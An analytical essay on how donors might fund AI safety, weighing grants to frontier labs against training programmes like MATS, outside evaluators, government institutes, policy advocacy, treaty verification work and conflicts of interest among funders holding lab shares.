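But suppose competition had made the powerful model worth 14 to the lab. Its expected value would have been 10.5 even without the research, so the lab would have released it with a 25% risk. The same research would then have cut the risk to 15%. A donor who thinks labs will release powerful models anyway should therefore worry much less about risk compensation.

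A reckless lab already takes almost as much risk as it can, so it has little room to take more, but it's also the least likely to adopt a safety technique that slows it down. A careful lab will adopt the technique, but may then release a model it had been holding back. The best work to fund may be safeguards for models that a careful lab already sells or has firmly decided to release.

A lab may also need months to turn a safety improvement into a more capable product, and the risk is lower until it does. If the most dangerous period lasts only a year or two, a delay of several months could preserve much of the benefit.

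For most safety work, labs probably offset only part of the benefit by taking more risk. The clearest exception is a technique that a lab needs before it will release a particular model. A donor should be wary of paying for such a technique, but will rarely need to, because a lab that wants to sell the model has a strong reason to pay for the technique.

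## Is it different to supply people instead of money?

The labs have far more money than any donor could give them, but skilled people are scarce. So donors may now do more for the labs' safety teams by training their future staff than by giving the companies money. A donor pays for the few months in which a physicist or software engineer retrains as a safety researcher, and a lab pays the salary afterwards.

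### Where the graduates go

The largest of these programmes is MATS, which trained 446 fellows in its first four years. Some of its mentors work at nonprofits and others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the summer of 2026, MATS offered each fellow 12 weeks of research with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing power, and housing, meals and travel. About 2,200 people applied, and MATS made about 120 offers.

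Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when writing to potential donors. He also said that Coefficient Giving already funded MATS well, but that MATS planned to grow.

The best available figures on where alumni work come from Kidd's comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*. About 80% of alumni work on AI safety. About 22% of all alumni do so at for-profit companies, including startups, so the share on frontier labs' safety teams must be lower. Kidd estimates that another 2% or so work on capabilities at frontier labs.

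In an informal count of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, about 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams. That is higher than Kidd's 2%, but some of the 30 may work on policy or security. It can also be hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni who had finished the full programme said they worked on capabilities. One was helping startups that aim to improve safety. The other two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and one of them described the job as "alignment and pretraining".

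At $40,800 per fellow, $10 million would train about 245 more fellows. If they followed the same paths as past fellows, about 54 would do safety work at companies, 142 would do it elsewhere, and 5 would work on capabilities at frontier labs. These estimates are too optimistic, because MATS couldn't grow that much without more mentors and good applicants. A $10 million grant to a lab might add only $1 million of safety work after displacement, enough to pay perhaps two or three researchers for a year. Even if nine in ten of the 54 would have found similar jobs without MATS, the other five or so would be a better result for the labs' safety teams than the grant.

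### What the labs save

These costs are hard to compare with what a lab would pay to find and train the same people, because the labs don't seem to publish that figure. Recruitment agencies often charge 20% to 25% of a new employee's first-year salary. For a researcher on $400,000, that would be $80,000 to $100,000. If each of the 54 people saved an employer $100,000, the total saving would be $5.4 million, more than half of what the donor had spent.

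Labs will also pay for training when they expect to hire the trainees. Anthropic has its own fellowship. It pays $2,100 a week, and over 40% of fellows get full-time jobs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-written page that may contain errors. Twelve weeks at that rate would be $25,200, compared with $15,000 at MATS.

One commenter on Kidd's post asked why scarce AI safety money should be spent on making recruitment easier for extremely rich companies. Kidd replied that MATS deliberately supports many kinds of research and makes people declare conflicts of interest. Those measures help keep MATS from simply serving the labs, but they don't explain why the labs shouldn't pay.

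Recruitment is clearly part of what MATS provides. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 named better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Someone who already had the skills and only needed a reference might well have joined a lab anyway, perhaps a year later.

The money this frees up for the labs matters less than it does with a grant, though. Most graduates don't go to the labs, and saving a few million dollars in recruitment fees wouldn't visibly change how fast Anthropic or Google trains its next model. It matters more whether the graduates themselves make a difference.

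### Advice about working at a lab

Many people who consider these jobs read the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In June 2023, its overall recommendation on working at a leading lab was "it's complicated". It wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and that any of them might be reducing the overall risk while staying at the frontier. It thought advancing capabilities was probably harmful in general, but that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm. For someone early in their career, it expected the skills and connections to matter more than the work itself.

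80,000 Hours rewrote *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) in August 2024, after the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal and the collapse of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Its verdict was still "it's complicated", but it now warned readers about OpenAI in particular. The 2023 version had advised against a few kinds of work, such as marketing and making large training runs more efficient, unless the applicant felt "awesome" about the lab. The new version extended this advice to the vast majority of jobs at frontier companies, including sales, design, HR and operations. 80,000 Hours still recommended jobs in safety research, information security and the design of safety policies, and thought some of them were probably among the most valuable jobs anywhere.

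That was still its advice in March 2026. A more recent page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells people already at frontier companies that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, employees' complaints about the company's political activities led OpenAI to make commitments. In the other two, people left, one to work at the UK's AI Security Institute and the other to found a nonprofit. The 2024 review had said that wanting to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. The two are compatible, because someone can be right to use influence they already have even if it wasn't a good reason to take the job.

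### Should a charity advertise jobs at OpenAI?

In mid-2024, critics called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. They argued that the company had shown it couldn't be trusted and that readers would take a listing as an endorsement, whatever the charity intended. One organiser of local AI safety groups considered telling people not to trust 80,000 Hours until it added warning labels.

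The manager of the job board replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI too, and had cut its listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. He argued that these jobs could be worth doing even at a reckless company, since preventing the theft of OpenAI's models would be good for the world even if OpenAI didn't care about catastrophe at all. Each listing also linked to the charity's article about working at AI companies.

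The security example is convincing because the benefit doesn't depend on managers listening to the security worker. Safety research is harder to defend in this way. One critic thought there was only a 25% chance that a job OpenAI called "safety" would reduce existential danger on balance. Others replied that the job descriptions made clear which roles were about catastrophic risk, and that people who joined to do this research had rarely been moved to product work against their will.

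But a company doesn't have to reassign anyone openly. A manager can ask for a slightly more commercial version of each project, and an employee who wants to keep the job has many reasons to agree. The critics had heard of OpenAI staff being pressed to make their safety research useful for products. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles during the hiring process.

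The charity's compromise seems reasonable, though a link to a long article is a weak warning. Applicants would learn more if each listing included a short note about broken promises to earlier safety teams.

Some critics, including Remmelt Ellen, think that safety work at a frontier lab mostly helps the company keep building more powerful models, so people who worry about catastrophe shouldn't do it. They add that anyone good enough to get such a job could already do good research elsewhere. The second argument is serious, but it doesn't apply to experiments that need an unreleased model. It also assumes that groups outside the labs have the money and managers to hire everyone who turns a lab down.

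### Would someone else do the job?

80,000 Hours rejects the argument that taking a harmful job is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. If a company offers you a job, it probably expects you to do it better than the next candidate would, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs can't find enough good people. By the same reasoning, a good candidate who takes a safety job adds something too.

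How much they add depends on what everyone involved would otherwise have done. Suppose a fellowship graduate does work worth 10 on a lab's safety team. Without the graduate, the lab would have hired a runner-up whose work there would have been worth 8, so the team gains only 2. But the runner-up is now free to join a nonprofit and do work worth 5. If the graduate came from an ordinary software job, the total gain is 7:

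10 − 8 + 5 = 7

If the graduate would otherwise have done work worth 6 at another nonprofit, the gain falls to 1. And if the graduate came from the software job, but the runner-up goes to a capabilities team and does harm worth 3, the result is a loss of 1:

10 − 8 − 3 = −1

The numbers are invented, but they show why a training programme does the most good when it brings in people who would never have worked on safety. There is some evidence that programmes do this. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom said that a specific project to recruit or support newcomers was among the most important influences on their path. But Coefficient Giving funds many such projects, and people can credit a programme with a choice they would have made a little later without it.

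The calculation also assumes that the graduate is better than the runner-up in ways that reduce the risk of catastrophe. A better programmer who doesn't care about the danger may just carry out the company's existing plan faster.

Kidd and his critics disagree about whether MATS still selects people who care about existential risk. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* claimed that by the end of the programme, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was wrong, and pointed out that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in the summer of 2025 and that measures of technical ability had risen. But he agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who were good at running experiments, and considered this "a feature, not a bug". Someone who had attended both an early and a recent cohort thought that most fellows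 were very worried about existential risk, though a few in the recent cohort seemed never to have thought about it.

Kidd's figures are about a different question from the one his critics were asking. A low acceptance rate shows that many people want a place, but some may want it because it leads to a very well-paid job. If a lab hires one of those people, the donor has mostly paid for the lab to get a slightly better employee than it would have found anyway.

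Recruitment can also backfire. Another commenter spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interest people in AI safety through workshops. The clearest effect on any participant was that one quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. We can't tell from one anecdote how common the problem is, but a recruiter has far less control over a career than a donor has over a restricted grant.

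### What people can do that money can't

Employees who disagree with how a company uses their work can object, resign or tell the public. Jan Leike could take his skills from OpenAI to Anthropic, but a grant to his old team would have stayed at OpenAI.

This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Junior researchers may not see the most worrying evidence, since labs share their most sensitive plans with only a small group. An employee can usually go public only once, because managers will then keep them away from secrets even if the law prevents the company from firing them. That gives employees a reason to wait for clearer evidence, perhaps until it's too late. OpenAI's old exit agreements and its disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 also give employees reasons to stay quiet.

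People also change when they join a company, because they make friends there, hear its side of every argument and often own its shares. 80,000 Hours reports that some of the people it consulted warned against lab jobs because the surroundings could change someone's mind without any good argument. It also warns that high pay makes some people stay longer than they think they should. One former OpenAI employee had concluded after careful thought that their alignment work was good, but a few months after quitting they were horrified by concerns they had dismissed. A donor to a lab faces some of the same pressure, but less of it, because they don't work there every day.

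High pay can do good if people give it away. Someone who earns $400,000 a year and donates a tenth gives $40,000, almost enough to train another MATS fellow. Anthropic's staff may be able to give much more now that the company's shares trade publicly. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected Anthropic donors to make far more money available for AI safety very soon. Such donations are an advantage of supplying people, but not specifically of supplying them to safety teams, since an engineer who trains more powerful models can donate too.

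Staff can lend a lab credibility, as a funder can. A single new researcher adds little, but a respected fellowship that regularly sends graduates to the lab adds more, especially if its website names the lab to attract applicants.

Supplying people avoids some of the objections to supplying money. It addresses a shortage, and the people can take what they know elsewhere. But managers still decide how many safety jobs there are. If a lab has room for 20 new safety researchers and 200 good people already apply, training another 50 will make the team slightly better but no bigger. The extra people will do more good at organisations that want to grow and can't find staff.

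### What should a funder of training do?

Training programmes look like a better use of money than grants to the labs, mainly because most of their graduates work outside the labs. A funder shouldn't treat a job at Anthropic as the best result of a fellowship. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many of the people now joining larger organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by starting or joining projects that bring others into the field. A grantmaker who funds such projects has an obvious reason to believe this, but the argument is consistent with the labs' ability to recruit for themselves. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in the autumn of 2026.

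Funders should ask programmes for better figures on where their graduates work. The category "for-profit companies" is too broad, because an interpretability startup and OpenAI raise quite different worries. A programme could report how many graduates work at each frontier lab, and on which kind of team, one and three years after they finish. It should try to reach every graduate. The 2025 alumni survey that MATS analysed had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

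Following the applicants who narrowly missed a place would be even more useful. MATS turns away about 2,000 people per cohort, and some of them must be almost as strong as the weakest who get in. If most of the applicants who narrowly missed are working on safety two years later, the programme is mainly helping employers choose whom to hire. If few are, it is probably creating new safety researchers.

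The labs should also pay for more of this training. It would cost a lab $40,800 per fellow, which is very little compared with the salary it later pays. But if labs paid a fee for each graduate they hired, the programme would have a reason to send them more people. A fixed yearly contribution would be safer, as long as the labs had no say in whom the programme accepts or where fellows go afterwards. If the labs refuse, a funder can still pay, but should count the money the labs save as a cost of the programme.

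Finally, besides technical training, fellows who are considering a lab should know how earlier safety teams fared, what they would do if a manager moved them to other work, and what would make them leave. In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested saving enough to cover 6 to 12 months without a salary. Saving that much is fairly easy on a lab researcher's pay, and it makes a promise to quit much more believable.

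## What else could the same money pay for?

A gift to a lab is a priority only if it does more good than the best other use of the money. Training new researchers is one alternative. Most other AI safety money goes to people already working in the field outside the labs, such as evaluators, independent researchers, government institutes and policy groups. A little goes to research on how countries could check that rivals are keeping an AI agreement.

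### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

These are rough estimates of what the larger private funders give to AI safety, based on grant databases and the funders' own statements up to the middle of 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
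| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, backed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

The total seems to have roughly tripled, from about $535 million to $1.75 billion. But some of this money may be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. Two of the largest 2026 figures are also extrapolated from part of the year.

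Governments also provide funding. Public records up to mid-2026 show about $159 million through the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million through ARIA (a British research agency), $36.5 million from Canada, and roughly $20 million each from Australia and the US National Science Foundation.

Anthropic alone may spend over $1 billion a year on safety, but all the groups outside the labs together now get more than that. The argument that outside work is neglected is therefore stronger for particular organisations and topics than for the field as a whole.

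None of these funders seems to be giving money to a frontier lab's safety team, and none seems to have published a rule against it. Coefficient Giving made one such grant in the past, the $30 million for OpenAI. That was about 5% of its total giving for AI safety, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy put at more than $580 million when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a reason for funding outsiders in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He thinks building guardrails for AI is a natural role for philanthropy because governments move too slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves.

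That isn't a ban on grants to labs, but Coefficient Giving's current plans also favour work outside them. Its *Project Tailwind* asks founders to start new organisations for critical problems "that no one owns". A problem that already has a team at Google DeepMind doesn't fit that description very well. There may also be no grants just because the labs aren't interested, since they have little reason to apply for $10 million.

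### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are small organisations. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists. Redwood Research mostly does research but also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

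Their income can be very uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop probably looks worse than it was, because US charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. Spending is a more useful measure, and at the 2024 rate, $10 million would keep Redwood running for more than three years. The same amount would cover about three days of Anthropic's safety work.

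Anthropic also argues for outside evaluators in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which recommends that leading companies pay independent bodies to review their safety claims. The labs could certainly afford all of this work, but readers would have less reason to trust a review if the evaluator needed the lab's money. Philanthropists can therefore provide independence that a lab can't buy, which makes displacement much less of a worry than it is with a grant to a safety team.

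The other objections partly apply to evaluators too. A lab might take a favourable review as permission to release a more dangerous model, and engineers can use a new test as a training target. But an evaluator can tell the public that a lab is wrong about its own model, which the lab's employees usually can't.

### Independent research

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a good case for funding researchers outside OpenAI. It argues that labs are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of useful research. Outsiders can work on theory and on unusual ideas that don't fit any company's plans, and those ideas will matter most if today's main methods stop working as models improve.

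The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project to fund such research, and OpenAI announced a $7.5 million gift to it. The fund has more than £27 million and usually gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million. Its topics include cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised smaller grants of $5,000 to $50,000, from a $1 million round by the platform grantmaking.ai. Coefficient Giving's average published AI safety grant in 2025 was larger, at about $1.8 million.

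A shortage of people to assess applications may limit this work more than a shortage of money. The Counterfactual, a blog that advocates far more political spending by the AI safety field, says the whole field has 30 to 60 grantmakers. It also says Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away $140 million last year with three investigators, or about $47 million each. Grantmakers that busy will tend to favor large grants to groups they already know. A donor with time to look for small, unfamiliar projects might therefore find good ones that the big funders have missed.

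A gift to a well-known group can still displace money, since Coefficient Giving may give it less if someone else gives more. But Coefficient Giving would probably spend what it saved on another safety project, whereas a lab might spend it on a training run. Let d be the displaced share of the gift, and let v be the value of the big funder's next-best grant, where an equal sum for the original project is worth 1. The gift's value per dollar is then:

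(1 − d) + d × v

If d is 0.8 and the next-best grant is half as good, this comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. By comparison, a grant to a lab with 90% displacement is worth 0.1 per dollar of safety work, even if the lab does no harm with the other 90%.

Outside research can also displace a lab's own work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes Coordinal Research, an independent group that was building safety tools. Coefficient Giving turned down its request for $1 million, and frontier labs then released similar features. This suggests that the grant would have paid for tools similar to ones the labs were going to build anyway.

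### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and funds research. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year, which is far more than METR or Redwood spends but less than Anthropic is estimated to spend on safety in a month. A government institute can see classified information, its findings can lead directly to a law, and its officials answer to voters rather than shareholders.

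A private donor usually can't do much to enlarge such an institute, and a government that received a gift might cut its own contribution, as some governments seem to have done after receiving health aid. Joint funds are more practical. The Alignment Project has private and government backers, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* mentions a $10.9 million research programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Open Philanthropy. Donors can also pay for fellowships that place technical experts in government.

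The main risk with government institutes is political. In 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new name doesn't necessarily mean different work, but a new government can quickly change an institute's purpose, which is a reason to keep some expertise in independent groups too.

### Policy advocacy

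The Counterfactual makes the strongest case for putting large sums into politics. It argues that labs can ignore any technical advance unless a law requires them to use it, and that safety research couldn't absorb billions of dollars. Advertising, film and election campaigns could, because they are already set up to spend that much. The paper proposes turning the public's mild support for AI regulation into an issue that decides votes. In the Yale Youth Poll's spring 2026 survey, AI came near the bottom of a list of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

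According to the blog, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since it sets a whole industry against one group, and companies lobby about many things besides catastrophic risks. Funding for the safety side has also grown. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. But Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has $125 million.

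Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, thought most concrete progress so far, such as export controls on chips and the EU's draft code of practice for general AI models, had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. Posting as lukeprog, he also wrote that a lack of political will is the biggest obstacle, and that people who are very worried should say so loudly. If he is right about where progress has come from, expert policy groups may do more with the next million dollars than a film would. An AI safety documentary that The Counterfactual discusses earned just $713,480 in American cinemas.

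Muehlhauser also described a funding gap. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. Muehlhauser said other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that good projects were scarcer than money. Oliver Habryka replied that the policy discouraged people from starting such projects. They could both be right, because one would expect few applicants if people thought the main funder wasn't interested.

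Advocacy doesn't make models more capable or save the labs money. But a badly written law could burden careful companies without stopping reckless ones, and a partisan campaign could turn half the country against AI safety. US law also limits lobbying by charities and bars them from supporting candidates, so some of the most useful gifts would not be tax-deductible.

### Checking agreements between countries

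Any joint pause would need an enforceable deal, which Dario Amodei expects to be very hard to reach. If the United States and China agreed not to train any model above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors would have to find the large data centres, count the chips and work out what they had been computing, ideally without seeing trade secrets or military work. Researchers have proposed on-site inspections, monitoring of electricity use, and chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of their computations.

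This may be the most neglected of the alternatives. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a joint call with Macroscopic Ventures, offered around $10 million for projects on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million. Neutral countries that could check an agreement were only one of its many topics, which also included outside evaluators and the chip supply chain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists related priorities, including data-centre certification and controls built into hardware.

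The objections to funding labs apply less to verification work than to anything else here. No lab would pay for it as part of an ordinary product, and it doesn't make models smarter. It also addresses competition between developers, which limits what a lab's own safety team can achieve. Countries may never reach an agreement, in which case most of the work would be wasted. But negotiators can't commission ten years of engineering when a treaty is nearly ready, so some of it has to start early.

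### Money now flows the other way

OpenAI received money from a philanthropist in 2017, but in 2026 it funds independent researchers itself. Its foundation has also promised to give at least $1 billion in a year, which Taylor describes as an early part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". The resilience programme covers biological threats and children's use of AI as well as the safety of AI models, so only a fraction of the money will go to the work discussed here.

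Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 could release much more. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety in a single year, they would spend more on the field than Coefficient Giving expects to in 2026.

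Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into its Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic says its board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The company also matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in donation matching, and that an earlier scheme gave three dollars for every dollar an early employee donated.

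All this makes a subsidy for Anthropic's safety team look odd. A $10 million grant would equal about 0.013% of the value of the shares that the company plans to give away. The donor would be paying for the company's safety work while its owners looked for charities to support, quite possibly including some that the donor had passed over to make the grant.

Not all the money has arrived yet, though. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and OpenAI won't list its shares before 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks few technology executives have ever managed to "empty the safe". The donors may also prefer other causes. The Public Benefit Fund has mentioned help for workers who lose out to AI, and many employees are interested in global health or animal welfare.

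### Why independent money may become more valuable

AI safety may soon have plenty of money overall but still little that is independent of the labs. Some organisations can use only independent money. METR told Transformer that it doesn't take donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and is usually even stricter in practice. Under this policy, another $1 billion from Anthropic's founders would add nothing to METR's budget, but a donor with no connection to AI could help straight away.

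Some causes may also get little money from the labs and their staff. Anthropic has said it won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Employees can still give to campaigns, but few are likely to fund one to shut down their employer. Transformer suggests that groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, will get very little of the new money.

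Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely a crash is in which frontier labs lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft said that Claude put the chance at 10%, and that they would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so their giving could fall at the same time as the labs'.

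Suppose that AI safety gets $2 billion a year and that $1.6 billion of this comes from wealth that rises and falls with AI shares. If those shares lost 80% of their value and donations fell in proportion, the field would get $0.72 billion a year, with $0.32 billion from AI wealth and $0.4 billion from other sources. Organisations that had doubled in size during the boom would have to dismiss many of their staff. A donor who had kept $50 million in investments unrelated to AI could then save several of those organisations.

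Another of Chen's commenters pointed out that money for AI safety might do much less good after a crash, because powerful AI would probably be further away. That is a fair point, but it depends on investors' enthusiasm being a good guide to the danger. It seems sensible for some donors to hold a reserve, but not for all of them to wait.

### Can people who own lab shares judge the labs?

Five of the six funders in the table have financial ties to a lab. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic Ventures (under an earlier name) invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Longview has no such ties itself, but some of the donors it advises may well own shares in AI companies.

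Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, the causes they care about still get more money when Anthropic does well. Suppose a charity expects to receive $50 million of Anthropic stock, and its research supports a rule that would cut the share price by 20%. Publishing the research could cost the charity $10 million, even if none of its staff owned shares.

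Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules don't always cover a financial interest shared by a whole field, such as the hope that one company's shares will go up. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Its policy defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and their official duties. That definition covers a grantmaker who is married to an applicant, but not an interest shared across the field.

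*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes a cycle in which effective altruists join AI companies, become rich, and give to the organisations that oversee those companies. If donors sincerely prefer groups with views similar to their own, groups that can work with the labs will grow and harsher critics won't, even if nobody is corrupt. In ten years, an observer might mistake the result for a consensus among experts.

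Rules on accepting money from AI companies and their employees vary a lot. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from lab employees. Transformer has its own conflict of interest, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A funder could also turn the group down because it disagreed with its strategy, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason was the real one.

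There is some evidence that people can criticise AI labs even when their funding gives them a reason not to. SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk, gets most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has always ranked Anthropic first but has repeatedly lowered its score, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Muehlhauser has posted a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticised frontier labs. These examples can't show how much criticism people kept to themselves.

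Anthropic's policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A good rule would cover this indirect interest too. An evaluator could refuse money from anyone with a large stake in a lab it reviews, and other safety groups could at least publish how much of their income comes from such people. Funders that own lab shares could sell them and diversify, which would also protect them against a crash.

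### What outsiders can't do

Independence doesn't give an outside group any power over a lab. METR tests unreleased models because companies let it, and a company that disliked its findings could end that access. This gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the labs even if it takes no money from the industry. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of the employee who dealt with METR shows how much outside access can depend on a few people inside the company.

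Outsiders also depend on labs to adopt their results, so donors should expect labs to ignore a larger share of outside work than of their own teams' work.

That disadvantage would have to be very large to cancel the effect of displacement. Suppose that 90% of a $10 million grant to a lab replaces its own spending, and that the lab uses 60% of the safety work that the rest pays for. The donor gets $0.6 million of useful work:

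$10 million × 0.1 × 0.6 = $0.6 million

An outside group that displaced nothing would match this if labs used 6% of its work. The comparison holds only if both groups could do the same research equally well, which isn't true of experiments on unreleased models.

Some work done outside the labs can be useful even if no lab adopts it. A government can act on an evaluator's warning, and inspectors could use a method for checking data centres without OpenAI's approval. These projects depend instead on politicians, who can be just as hard to persuade.

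### Grants that come with access

A donor could pay researchers at a university or nonprofit to study a lab's models, if the lab agreed to give them access to certain ones. The researchers might then have the access of lab employees while remaining independent of the lab. Little public money seems to go to such arrangements.

The closest examples all fall short. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. But the research is on models that anyone can download, so the grant provides computing power more than access. The Alignment Project can add computing power and expert support to its grants, but that doesn't guarantee that a lab will give researchers access to its latest model. METR and Redwood saw OpenAI's internal records after the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI chose which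 week they looked at.

The details of the agreement matter more than the size of the grant. Before the grant is paid, the lab should agree in writing which models and records the researchers can see, for how long, and how much computing power they will have. The researchers should have the right to publish their conclusions after giving the lab a short time, perhaps 30 days, to ask them to remove trade secrets or dangerous details. They should also be free to say so if the lab withdraws access early.

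Donors should pay the researchers directly rather than through the lab. The researchers could then keep their salaries and study something else if the lab backed out, and the donation wouldn't go into the company's general budget. The lab would still have to contribute computing power and staff time, and its willingness to bear that expense would show that it wanted the work done. If it turned down qualified researchers offered free on reasonable terms, the donor would also learn something useful about the lab's interest in the work.

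Such a project could still help the lab commercially, and the lab might offer access only to researchers it expected to be friendly. A donor could reduce the second problem by having an independent panel choose the researchers. Several donors could also make the same offer to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at once and publish the replies, so that people could see if one lab refused an offer that a competitor accepted.
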